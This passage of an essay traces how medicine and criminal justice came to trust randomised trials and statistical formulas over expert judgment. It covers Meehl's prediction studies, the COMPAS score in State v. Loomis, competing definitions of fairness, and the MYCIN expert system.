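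The new standard also applied to drugs approved since 1938, and some companies defended theirs with the old kind of evidence. One of them, Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, submitted a sample testimonial letter from a doctor along with its studies. In 1973 the Supreme Court ruled that the company should have had a hearing, but it upheld the standard, noting Congress's concern that "impressions or beliefs of physicians, no matter how fervently held, are treacherous".

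### Ranking the evidence

The law determined which drugs companies could sell, but doctors still chose among them. In 1992 a group led by Gordon Guyatt of McMaster University in Canada proposed what they called evidence-based medicine. They wanted doctors to rely less on intuition, unsystematic experience and reasoning from how the body works, and more on published studies that they had learned to assess for themselves.

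The movement ranks evidence by how well its method guards against bias. The usual ranking puts systematic reviews of randomised trials at the top, followed by single trials, non-randomised studies and case reports. Expert opinion comes at or near the bottom. The ranking is still in use. In *Importance of randomisation*, an editorial in a journal for hospital pharmacists, Wiffen (2025) complains that much of what the journal receives belongs at the lower end.

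A junior doctor who has read the trials can now correct a professor. Few doctors have time to read them all, so most rely on guidelines written by a committee. They still have to trust the committee, but anyone who doubts a recommendation can look up the studies it cites.

Many doctors object that they treat one patient, while a trial reports an average. In 1865 the physiologist Claude Bernard mocked averages with the story of a colleague who collected urine at a busy railway station to analyse the average European's. For example, the streptomycin figures imply that out of 100 such patients, about 73 would survive six months on bed rest alone and about 93 would if they also took the drug. If the drug kills nobody, it saves 20 of them, but the trial can't identify which 20. It also can't rule out that the drug would save 25 and kill 5.

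Defenders of trials reply that a doctor who departs from the average is also generalising from other patients, but from fewer of them and without a control group. If he believes that some kinds of patient respond differently, researchers can test that, although results for subgroups can mislead. In 1988 a trial with more than 17,000 patients found that aspirin clearly reduced deaths after a heart attack. To illustrate the danger, the researchers also divided the patients by star sign, and aspirin seemed not to help Geminis and Libras.

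The result of a randomised trial is a good reply to a doctor with a hunch, but it is less convincing when the patient would not have qualified for the trial. A 60-year-old with tuberculosis was too old for the streptomycin trial, so his doctor had to judge whether its result applied to him. That depended partly on how the drug and the disease worked.

### Cures without explanations

In 1948 nobody could explain how streptomycin stopped the bacteria. Biologists found out only in the 1960s that the drug interferes with how bacteria make proteins. The trial did not need this explanation, because it only compared the outcomes of patients who had received the drug with those of patients who had not. A reader who knew no chemistry could still follow how the envelopes worked, and the James Lind Library's *Medical Research Council (1948)* calls the report a landmark because it described these precautions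 in such detail. People now make a similar case for trusting opaque AI systems.

Trials can also correct explanations that are plausible but wrong. In the 1980s cardiologists gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often come before sudden death. When researchers ran a large trial of two of these drugs, 63 of the 755 patients taking them died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

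Researchers can learn little from a trial result about when a treatment will stop working. In the second six months of the streptomycin trial, the treated patients lost much of their advantage. Mitchison and Armitage report that doctors found strongly resistant bacteria in 35 of the 41 cases they counted. Once researchers understood that resistance was the problem, they tried adding a second drug, para-aminosalicylic acid. Kerantzas and Jacobs report that resistance then appeared in at most 9% of cases. According to *Protocol*, a plan for a review of research on face masks, Hill did not think the first trial had established that streptomycin was effective, because of what he knew about resistance.

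### What the organisers still decide

The organisers of a trial have to choose which outcome counts. Deaths were the better measure in the streptomycin trial, but if the committee had judged the drug by whether it cleared bacilli from the sputum, a standard test on the figures in the table would have given a p-value of about .06, just above the usual threshold for significance.

The people who design a trial choose who can take part. Limiting it to a narrow group makes a treatment's effect easier to detect, because the patients vary less, but doctors then have to guess whether the result applies to other patients.

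Deciding when to stop a trial is harder. Researchers who check their results five times, and stop as soon as a result reaches the 5% significance level, will judge a useless treatment effective about 14% of the time. So they usually set a stricter threshold for early checks and have an independent committee review the results. The committee still has to weigh the interests of patients in the trial against those of future patients, who would benefit from firmer evidence.

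In 1969 the investigators in a large American diabetes trial stopped giving patients the drug tolbutamide. Heart and circulatory disease had killed 26 of the 204 patients taking it, compared with 10 of the 205 on a placebo. Many diabetes specialists rejected the finding. They had prescribed tolbutamide for years with apparently good results, and some argued that chance had put patients with weaker hearts in the tolbutamide group. The bitter dispute kept the FDA from settling the wording of a warning label until 1984.

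## Prediction formulas against clinicians and judges

A randomised trial compares the average results of two treatments, but parole boards, psychiatrists and admissions committees have to predict what one person will do. To judge whether a prisoner would offend again if released, a parole board usually read his file, perhaps interviewed him, and discussed the case.

In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess tried using arithmetic instead of expert judgment to predict which parolees would commit another crime. Working with the Illinois parole board, he collected the records of 3,000 men paroled from three prisons. He checked 21 facts about each man, such as his age, offence, earlier crimes and whether he had ever held a job, and counted how many were favourable. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports that only one of the 68 men with at least 16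 favourable facts committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

Prison psychiatrists had also made predictions. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that they were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided. Recht gives somewhat different figures for two of the psychiatrists. When predicting success, the count was right about 86% of the time, and the psychiatrists 85% and 80%. When predicting failure, the count was right about 51% of the time, and the psychiatrists 30% and 51%. By either account, the count, which a clerk could do, was roughly as accurate as a trained psychiatrist, or better.

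Burgess wanted a more liberal parole system, and he hoped that his count would be fairer and less political than a board's discretion.

### Collecting facts and combining them

The psychologist Paul Meehl of the University of Minnesota turned such comparisons into a general argument in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Freud's ideas had drawn him to psychology as a schoolboy, but his teachers at Minnesota were strict behaviourists who trusted only what they could measure. In the book, he asks when a clinician's understanding of a person predicts better than a table of past cases.

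Meehl separated two jobs that people tend to treat as one: collecting the facts about a case and combining them into a prediction. He thought skilled people might be indispensable for collecting the facts, since a machine could not notice a patient's expression. He asked only who or what should combine them. In clinical prediction, an expert combines the facts in his head. In mechanical prediction, also called statistical or actuarial, a formula or table is used instead.

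Wittman's 1941 study of electric shock treatment for schizophrenia shows why the distinction matters. Wittman built a scale to predict how well patients would do, using 30 items from their histories and psychiatric examinations. Many of the items were impressions, including whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character in Freud's sense. The hospital's psychiatrists made their own predictions at a staff conference. By the figures that Grove and Meehl reprint, the scale was right for about 81% of the 343 patients and the psychiatrists for about 45%. Psychiatric impressions, even speculative ones, were useful when they were added up by rule.

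Meehl compared the clinician to a supermarket customer who looks at his heap of shopping and suggests to the cashier that it comes to about $17. Real customers let the cashier add up the prices, because everyone knows that people are bad at adding in their heads.

Extra information did not help the experts beat the formulas either. In a 1943 study by Theodore Sarbin, counsellors predicted the grades of new college students. They knew each student's aptitude score and school record, and they also had personality and interest tests, an eight-page questionnaire and an interview. Sarbin's equation used only the aptitude score and the school record, but it predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did and men's grades better.

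By 1954 Meehl had found about 20 studies that compared the predictions of a formula with those of experts. Once an error in one study was corrected, the formula was at least as accurate as the experts in all of them.

### What 136 studies found

Meehl's colleague William Grove later collected 136 studies of health and human behaviour, on subjects including recovery from cancer, business failures and parole violations. He left out any study in which the formula had information that the experts lacked. In most of the rest, the experts had more information than the formula.

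Grove and Meehl counted a difference as clear if it was about as large as the difference between 50% and 60% accuracy. By that standard, formulas were clearly better in 64 studies and experts in 8, and the two were roughly tied in the other 64. Grove and four colleagues published the full analysis in 2000 and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on how they analysed the data, formulas were clearly better in 33 to 47% of the studies and experts in 6 to 16%.

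In about half the studies, it made little difference whether a person or a formula combined the information, so the results are less lopsided than people sometimes suggest. But even when the two do equally well, the formula is usually cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

Grove hoped to find subjects on which experts did better than formulas, so that experts could specialise in them. He found none, because the eight studies that favoured experts had nothing obvious in common. Long experience and professional training made little difference to how experts did against the formula.

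*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) looked only at mental health practitioners. Statistical methods also had a modest advantage across its 67 studies, with a margin of 13% in the most carefully selected comparisons. Recht reports that 52% of those 48 comparisons favoured the statistical method and 10% favoured the clinician.

The results are harder to interpret in medical diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concludes that differences between doctors and formulas probably came from different thresholds for calling a patient sick. A cautious doctor who orders many scans will miss few broken bones but scan many patients who have none. A formula with a higher threshold will lead to fewer needless scans but more missed fractures. Neither is simply more accurate, so a hospital choosing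 between them must decide how many needless scans it would accept to catch one more fracture.

*The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) also objects that most of the psychological research tests whether a prediction of illness was right, which reveals little about how well doctors or formulas judge the probability of illness. A patient with a 55% chance of cancer and one with a 95% chance may both count as "ill", but a surgeon might reasonably operate only on the second.

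### Why crude formulas do well

One reason formulas outperform clinicians is that a formula always gives the same result for the same data. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he worked out the formula that best reproduced the clinician's ratings, then applied it to the patients. Every formula was more accurate than the clinician it was based on. The clinicians had reasonable ideas about which test scores mattered but applied them inconsistently. The improvement was small, but other researchers had repeated the finding in 15 studies by 1981.

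The exact weights in a formula also matter less than one might expect. Suppose the best formula for predicting success at law school gives college grades twice the weight of an entrance test, and the two measures have a correlation of 0.5. If an admissions officer puts them on the same scale and just adds them together, her totals will have a correlation of 0.98 with the formula's, so she will rank the applicants in almost the same order.

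The psychologist Robyn Dawes did most to develop this argument. In 1974 he and Bernard Corrigan found that formulas with randomly chosen weights did about as well as formulas modelled on clinicians, so long as each fact counted in the right direction. Equal weights even have an advantage when a formula is used in a new place, because weights fitted closely to one clinic's patients partly reflect chance features of that group. Grove and Meehl therefore expect that when the ideal weights for two clinics differ considerably, a simple sum will usually predict better at either clinic than the other clinic's formula.

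Equal weights are not the best, however. In Grove's data, formulas with fitted weights did better than plain sums of raw scores. A plain sum will also do badly if one fact matters far more than all the others. Somebody still has to decide which facts to include and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Burgess relied on expert opinion for both decisions, so his count depended on the judgment of people who knew prisoners, though not on their judgment of any particular prisoner.

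### One person and the average

Many clinicians objected that they were dealing with individuals. The psychologist Gordon Allport made this argument in 1942. Suppose 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again. Allport thought it a mistake to conclude that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending, because his future depends on the pattern of his own life, not on how many others relapse.

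Doctors also objected to randomised trials on the grounds that group statistics don't apply to the individual case. The same reply applies here, since an expert's experience also comes from other people's cases. Grove and Meehl give the example of a prisoner who is forced to play Russian roulette once and can choose between a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers and a revolver with five. Although he will play only once, the odds still give him a reason to choose the gun with one bullet.

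They concede that it can be hard to say which odds apply. An insurer could estimate Meehl's chance of dying within a year from the fact that he was a 75-year-old white man. Accounting for his damaged heart valve would raise the estimate, and accounting for his daily five-mile walk would lower it. Each estimate would be correct for a different group of men, and Meehl belonged to all of those groups.

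Meehl's best-known example is an extreme case of this difficulty. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, and we then learn that he has broken his leg and is in a hip cast. Nobody would stick with the formula. The researchers who built it left out broken legs because they are rare, but there are many kinds of rare facts, and together these might affect a good number of cases. Experts often cite this example when they overrule a formula.

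Grove and Meehl reply with arithmetic. Suppose a formula predicts correctly for 700 of 1,000 prisoners, and a parole board departs from it in 100 cases. The board will finish with 720 correct predictions if it is right in 60 of those cases, but only 680 if it is right in 40. Experts hardly ever did better than the formula overall, so Grove and Meehl conclude that when experts departed from it, they were wrong at least as often as they were right. Experts remember the cases in which they would have corrected the formula and forget those in which they would have replaced a correct prediction with a wrong one.

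Unlike most exceptions, a broken leg is also easy to see, and everyone knows how it affects a person's plans. A parole officer who senses that a prisoner has changed can't be sure that the change is real or that such changes prevent crime.

But as Grove and Meehl admit, their arithmetic can't show that deliberate overrides do harm. Most disagreements between an expert and a formula probably arise because the expert weighs the same facts inconsistently, and these mistakes could hide a smaller number of good overrides. Grove and Meehl thought experts should overrule a formula only for a very clear reason, and in 1996 they knew of no study that had tested whether this helps.

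*Discretion in Hiring* (2018), by the economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, examined managers in 15 firms who could overrule a job test's recommendations. The more often managers overruled the test, the sooner their hires left. This suggests that many of them were following mistaken hunches or preferences instead of acting on relevant facts the test had missed. The jobs were low-skilled service work, so the finding may not apply to psychiatrists, or to doctors who overrule an AI system's reading of a scan.

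### When the formula has to win

Recht, a computer scientist, thinks Meehl's result is close to a mathematical necessity once one accepts Meehl's terms. Under those terms, there is a short list of possible outcomes, the expert and the formula have the same machine-readable facts, and both are scored by their average success over many cases.

Under these conditions, people whose recorded facts are identical form a group, and nothing in the record distinguishes one member from another. Let *q* be the share of the group who go on to offend, let *p* be the prediction for each member, and let *S* be the penalty for error. The group's average penalty is then:

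average penalty = *q* × *S*(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) × *S*(*p*, 0)

Here *S*(*p*, 1) is the penalty for predicting *p* when the person offends, and *S*(*p*, 0) is the penalty when he does not. The best prediction is the value of *p* that makes the total smallest, and it depends only on *q* and the choice of penalty. Suppose 30 of 100 prisoners with identical records offend again, and the penalty is the squared difference between *p* and the outcome (1 or 0). Predicting the group's actual rate, 0.3, for everyone gives the lowest possible average penalty, 0.21. Predicting 0.5 gives 0.25.

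Recht calls this "metrical determinism", because the choice of score determines which method is best. Meehl had similarly concluded that "always the actuary will have the final word". If a clinician says he feels surer than usual about a case, we can only look up how often he was right when he felt that way.

The proof shows only that some formula is at least as good as any expert with the same facts. The person who builds a real formula doesn't know the true rates and may estimate them badly. The proof also doesn't cover experts who have information the formula leaves out. Sarbin's counsellors could in principle have used their interviews to do better than the equation. Their failure to do so is an empirical finding that nobody could have deduced from decision theory. Recht's claim that formulas win "almost by definition" therefore explains only part of the evidence.

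Formulas also go out of date. Grove and Meehl answer that a clinician's experience does too, and that in 1996 nobody had measured how fast either happens. Recht thinks formulas go out of date quickly. For this reason, technology companies constantly update theirs with new data, whereas a medical risk score may stay the same for decades. He also worries that practitioners who defer to formulas will lose their skills and stop paying attention.

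Recht's deepest objection is to how predictions are scored. An official who handles thousands of cases may care about average success, but each person cares about the outcome of their own case. A family doctor or trial judge may also consider benefits to that person that no one recorded. A companion essay, *A Bureaucratic Theory of Statistics* (Recht, 2025), describes statistics as the mathematics of bureaucracy, which lets officials govern by clear and transparent rules that they fix before seeing the data. However, American courts have also adopted formulas that only the companies that sell them can inspect.

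### A secret score in court

In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and to driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report that included Loomis's high scores from COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate his risk of offending again from one to ten.

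The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender should go to prison. The judge nevertheless told Loomis that he was, according to COMPAS, "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation, citing the score, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

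Loomis appealed, arguing that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and could not check the score's accuracy because Northpointe kept its method secret. An expert witness testified that the judge did not know how COMPAS compared Loomis with other people, or even whether those people lived in Wisconsin. According to midpage's *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, the state had not finished its own study of whether the scores were accurate there.

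The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores if they observed certain limits and cautions, and found that this judge had independent reasons for his decision. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) reports that the vote was 7–0 and that the developer said he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

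Loomis's judge had also said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. That helped keep the sentence from being overturned, but it makes it impossible to tell what the score contributed. A judge has to explain a sentence and can be overruled on appeal, but if part of his explanation is a number he can't explain, he is accountable only for the rest.

COMPAS is a mechanical procedure, since the same answers always give the same score, but it is not transparent to the defendant. He can check that the file has his age and convictions right, but he can't see how much each one counts. Anyone could have repeated Burgess's count with a pencil. The COMPAS method is secret rather than opaque in the strict sense, because people at Northpointe know how it works and a court could order them to explain it. In *United States v. Ellis*, for example, a court ordered a company to show the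 defence the code of its DNA-analysis program.

Outsiders can still test a secret score by comparing it with what happened later, and the results for COMPAS are not impressive. Dnews' *Μπορούν οι αλγόριθμοι να δικάζουν;*, a Greek article on algorithms in court, cites a 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid in which untrained online volunteers predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which was right in about 65% of cases. Among the black and white defendants in the Florida data that researchers usually use to test COMPAS, a prediction that nobody would reoffend would have been right about 54% of the time.

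### Two meanings of a fair score

The Florida data come from Broward County, where the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with arrests over the following two years. It reported in 2016 that COMPAS was biased. Among people who were not arrested again, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk.

Northpointe replied that the score was fair because it meant the same thing for everyone. Black and white defendants whom it rated high-risk were about equally likely to offend again. Both sides had their figures right, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows why. Four quantities describe how a yes-or-no risk rating performs in any group:

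- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group who offend again.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high-risk who offend again.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score rated low-risk.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of people who do not offend again but whom the score rated high-risk.

These are tied together by the equation:

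FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Northpointe's definition of fairness requires the same positive predictive value (PPV) in both groups, while ProPublica's requires the same error rates. Suppose the PPV is 0.6 and the false negative rate (FNR) is 0.35 in both groups, but 50% of one group and 40% of the other reoffend. With 1,000 people in each group, the numbers are as follows.

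| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Offend again | 500 | 400 |
| Reoffenders rated high-risk | 325 | 260 |
| Others rated high-risk | 217 | 173 |
| People who do not offend again | 500 | 600 |
| False-positive rate | 43% | 29% |

A high-risk rating is correct 60% of the time in both groups, but people who will not reoffend are much more likely to receive one in the first group. If the score rated 29% of non-reoffenders high-risk in each group and its high-risk ratings were still correct 60% of the time, it would miss about 57% of reoffenders in the first group and 35% in the second. In the Broward data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so Chouldechova concludes that no cut-off could have satisfied both sides.

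The equation holds for any way of sorting people into high and low risk, including a judge's intuition. Judges whose predictions were equally reliable for both groups would also have unequal error rates. This would have been hard to show, because judges seldom record a prediction for every defendant. ProPublica could examine COMPAS because each defendant's file contained a score.

*This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) argues that each definition of fairness suits somebody's interests. A defendant who will not reoffend wants a low chance of being rated dangerous by mistake, and one no higher for people of his race than for others. An official who uses the scores needs a score of 7 to mean the same risk for every defendant.

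Requiring equal false alarm rates can also have perverse results. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) shows that a designer could equalize the rates by ignoring information that separates lower-risk from higher-risk black defendants. In its example, the score for black defendants becomes barely better than chance. This would not help low-risk black defendants, because their good records would no longer count.

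Both definitions also depend on the outcome the researchers recorded. ProPublica had data on arrests, not on all crimes committed. If police watch black neighbourhoods more closely, black defendants will be arrested more often for the same behaviour, and a score that predicts arrests accurately will overstate how dangerous they are. Validation can't detect this error, because it checks the score against the same arrest data.

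### Where officials use scores now

Prison authorities are using such scores for more decisions. The US Justice Department's 2025 list of its AI systems includes one that predicts misconduct by new federal prisoners and assigns their security level, and another that predicts reoffending (FedScoop, *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*). RAND's *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (2026) finds that there is still limited shared understanding of how criminal-justice AI tools work and where officials use them.

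Michigan planned to start testing software for setting prisoners' security levels in several men's prisons in December 2026. Committees of prison staff had previously decided which of five levels a prisoner belonged in, according to the Russian article *Мичиган запускает ИИ-алгоритм для сортировки заключённых по уровню опасности* (2026). The software, from the non-profit Recidiviz, will now play a central part. The prisons department expects it to predict violence about 30% better, but has not explained how it arrived at that figure. A Ukrainian report, bzh.life's *У в'язницях США штучний інтелект прогнозуватиме, наскільки небезпечними можуть бути ув'язнені*, says it is also unclear whether the software will decide or only advise.

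Whether judges have to follow a risk score can matter more than the formula that produces it. Kentucky made risk scores compulsory before trial in 2011 but left judges free to disregard them. Judges released more defendants for a while and then went back to their old habits, according to a 2018 study by Megan Stevenson, reported by Dnews. White defendants gained most from the change.

In Louisiana, a risk score alone can bar a prisoner from applying for parole. bzh.life describes Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair and had no disciplinary violations in prison. He couldn't apply because the state's program, TIGER, rated him a moderate risk. His situation is close to a real broken-leg case, and Meehl would have let someone take his disability into account, though one such prisoner doesn't show that TIGER is inaccurate on average.

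### Is it wrong to prefer judgment?

Parole boards and hospitals make decisions about people's freedom and health, often with public money. For experts to ignore a more accurate formula in such decisions, Grove and Meehl write, is "not only unscientific and irrational, it is unethical". They are especially critical of clinicians who call formulas cold. In their view, a clinician who prefers a less reliable method because it feels warmer is using the patient for his own emotional satisfaction.

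In *Algorists Dream of Objectivity*, Galison draws on the history of science to answer them. He accepts that mechanical objectivity is a virtue but denies that it is the whole of science, and he points out that scientific virtues can conflict. For example, a very sensitive instrument may fluctuate so much that nobody can repeat a measurement. He also cites astronomers and doctors who, through trained judgment, learned to sort stellar spectra and brain-wave recordings better than any rule available at the time.

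These examples weaken Meehl's argument less than Galison supposes. The astronomers were identifying what they saw, which Meehl would call collecting facts, and he was happy for skilled people to do that. He doubted their ability to combine the facts afterwards, and Galison gives no example of people who did this better than a formula.

Galison is more persuasive about secrecy. After the Second World War, Kodak and Ilford made a film that could record the tracks of subatomic particles. Physicists were delighted with it until the companies told them its composition was a trade secret, so they could never be fully confident they understood what they were seeing. A defendant facing a secret score has more to lose than the physicists did, and Galison argues that objectivity, trade secrets and openness may conflict in a courtroom.

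Accurate prediction is also only part of a court's job. The Wisconsin Supreme Court noted that only some of the purposes of a sentence concern future crime. A perfect prediction that Loomis would offend again would not have settled how much punishment he deserved for fleeing a traffic officer. Grove and Meehl's charge is strongest where everyone agrees on the outcome to predict and wants only to predict it well, as when a doctor estimates whether a treatment will work.

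Even in court, judges seldom have to choose between a secret formula and unaided judgment. Anne Milgram, a former attorney general of New Jersey, led a team at the Arnold Foundation that examined more than 900 possible risk factors and kept the nine most predictive. The foundation has published those nine and the points each one adds. Crude formulas usually predict nearly as well as refined ones, so a court that required a score defendants could add up themselves would probably lose very little accuracy.

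## Expert systems: writing a specialist's judgment down as rules

A formula like Burgess's needs records of many past cases with known outcomes. Where such records were missing, there were often specialists who knew what to do. From the mid-1960s, computer scientists interviewed these specialists, wrote down what they said as if-then rules, and built programs that chained the rules to reach a conclusion about a new case. They called these programs expert systems.

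Meehl had wanted a formula to combine the facts that skilled people collected, whereas the builders of expert systems wanted to copy how a specialist combined them. Specialists supplied the rules, and the builders usually counted a program as right when specialists agreed with it. The builders had some reason for optimism, since Lewis Goldberg's formulas had slightly outperformed the clinicians they were modelled on.

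A group at Stanford University began DENDRAL, one of the earliest of these programs, in 1965. A chemist puts an unknown compound into a mass spectrometer, which breaks up its molecules and weighs the pieces. DENDRAL used chemists' knowledge of how molecules break to work out which structures could have produced those pieces. Much of this knowledge was written directly into the program's code, so it was slow to change. In the 1970s the same laboratory built MYCIN, a medical program, and tried to put all the specialist knowledge into rules. The AI pioneer Allen Newell called MYCIN the "granddaddy of expert systems" in his foreword to the builders' account of it, *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984).

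### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

MYCIN recommended antibiotics for severe infections, at first blood infections and later meningitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the brain. Doctors have to start treating such patients before the laboratory identifies the organism, and MYCIN's builders had found considerable evidence that doctors often chose the wrong drug.

A typical rule reads roughly like this in English: if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a staining test), is shaped like a rod and grows without oxygen, then there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*. The builders meant each rule to stand alone, so that a specialist could add or change one without reprogramming the rest. They ended up with about 450 rules, plus tables with another 1,000 facts.

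The program applied these rules by backward chaining, starting from the question and working back to the evidence. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules whose conclusions concerned an organism's identity. It then treated each condition in those rules as a smaller question. If other rules could answer it, the program tried them; otherwise it asked the doctor. This kept the questions relevant, though the builders had to add some common sense by hand. For example, they added a rule that a male patient is not pregnant, so that the program would not waste time on reasoning that depended on pregnancy.

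A doctor could type WHY instead of answering a question. The program then displayed the rule it was trying to apply, and typing WHY again displayed the rule that had made the first one relevant. Typing HOW displayed the rules that had established a fact. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the book's closing chapter, explains that the builders included these commands because they assumed physicians would not take advice from a source they could not examine.

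The replies were limited but accurate, since the rules on the screen were the ones that produced the advice. The builders also recorded each rule's author, justification and supporting literature. A doctor could learn, for example, that one rule about fungal meningitis took the patient's race into account, and could look up the article behind it, whereas Eric Loomis could not find out anything like that about COMPAS.

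However, MYCIN could not explain the medical reasons behind its rules. A doctor who asked why it would not give tetracycline to a young child would see a rule about the child's age, but not that the drug permanently discolours growing teeth, because the program could apply the rule without that fact. This also made MYCIN a poor teaching tool. Its builders had expected students to learn from the rules, but students found them hard to remember without the medical reasoning that connected them.

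### Certainty factors

Few medical rules hold every time, so each of MYCIN's rules carried a certainty factor, a number for how strongly its conditions support its conclusion. Shortliffe (1976), in *Computer-Based Medical Consultations*, set out the method, which other builders widely adopted. He and his colleagues asked specialists how much more strongly they would believe the conclusion once they knew the conditions were true. In terms of probability, the number was meant to be roughly:

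certainty factor ≈ (probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

A rule that raises the probability of an organism from 20% to 60% has a factor of 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. In other words, it removes half of the remaining doubt. When two rules support the same conclusion, the program combines their factors *a* and *b* like this:

combined factor = *a* + *b* × (1 − *a*)

Suppose the *Bacteroides* rule, with its factor of 0.6, and another rule, with a factor of 0.5, both apply. The first removes 60% of the doubt and the second removes half of the remaining 40%, so the result is 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8. The order of the rules makes no difference.

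The calculation assumes that the two rules rely on separate evidence. A high fever and a high white cell count both indicate a serious infection, so treating them as separate evidence can count the same thing twice. Many weak clues also add up to near certainty. Ten rules of 0.4 each, for example, give 0.99. The program ignored any conclusion below 0.2 to avoid pursuing every remote possibility. Two rules of 0.1 in favour of *Streptococcus* give 0.19, so on their own they would not have put it on the list.

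The builders later conceded that their attempt to derive certainty factors from probability theory was flawed. The numbers combined how likely an organism was with how dangerous it would be to leave it untreated, and the specialists could not or would not give separate figures. But MYCIN's recommendations hardly changed when two members of the group varied the factors over a wide range. Robyn Dawes had similarly found that the exact weights in prediction formulas mattered little.

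### The blinded test

Shortliffe first tested MYCIN by showing its advice on 15 patients to five Stanford specialists, who approved of just under 75% of it. A second study, with specialists from several centres, gave about the same figure. According to *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter of the book, the builders were disappointed, because they wanted 90% approval before any doctor used the program on patients. But they did not know how a human specialist would have scored. The judges also knew they were assessing a computer, and some plainly objected to the idea. One wrote that the program lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is".

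The third study, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), compared the program's prescriptions with people's. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult cases of meningitis from hospital records. The researchers gave the same written summaries to MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists at Stanford, a research fellow, a resident (a doctor in training) and a medical student. They added the treatment each patient had actually received, which made ten prescriptions per patient. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a program.

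| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases where most judges accepted the treatment (out of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| The patients' own doctors | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
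| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five Stanford specialists averaged 55.5%. MYCIN scored highest, with two more approvals out of 80 than the best specialist. That margin is too small to show that MYCIN was better, especially with only ten patients, but the result does show that its advice was about as acceptable as the specialists'.

The judges in the study often disagreed with one another. For one patient, four of them would have given penicillin alone, as MYCIN did. The other four would have added a second drug, and they rejected MYCIN's choice. On average, two judges disagreed about four times in ten on whether a prescription was acceptable. A few rejected treatments identical to their own recommendations, perhaps because they were considering the doses, which they had been told to ignore. A later analysis scored the judges' own recommendations in the same way, and half the judges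 scored higher than every original prescriber, including MYCIN.

MYCIN's builders accepted that experts can all be wrong together, but they still called the program "correct" whenever it agreed with them. They had a reasonable argument against judging it by patient outcomes instead, since people with these infections sometimes die despite the best treatment and recover despite the wrong one. The last column of the table is closer to a real check, because the laboratory eventually identified the organisms. But a doctor can do well on it by prescribing more drugs than the patient needs. The patients' own doctors gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

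### Why no hospital used it

The builders had intended to try MYCIN on the wards but never did, and they stopped developing its medical knowledge in 1978, before the blinded study appeared. *Major Lessons from This Work* gives mostly practical reasons. A consultation meant typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, some of them about laboratory results already stored on other computers in the same building. Doctors could not enter the fact they thought most important until the program asked for it. MYCIN ran only on expensive research computers and covered only a few kinds of infection, and most doctors would rather phone a specialist.

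A doctor who followed MYCIN's advice would also remain responsible for the treatment, and could be legally negligent if he prescribed a drug without understanding why. The builders' survey confirmed that physicians wanted explanations, but MYCIN offered them and this was not enough to get it adopted. The builders admitted that they had naively expected a program that performed well on an important problem to spread by itself.

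### XCON at Digital Equipment

Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer maker, had a more routine problem that suited a program better. It let customers choose the parts of their computers, so most orders were unique. Someone had to check that each order was complete and work out where about 90 components should go. Digital had failed several times to automate this with ordinary software. In December 1978 it turned to John McDermott of Carnegie-Mellon University, who wrote a program called R1. Digital later renamed it XCON.

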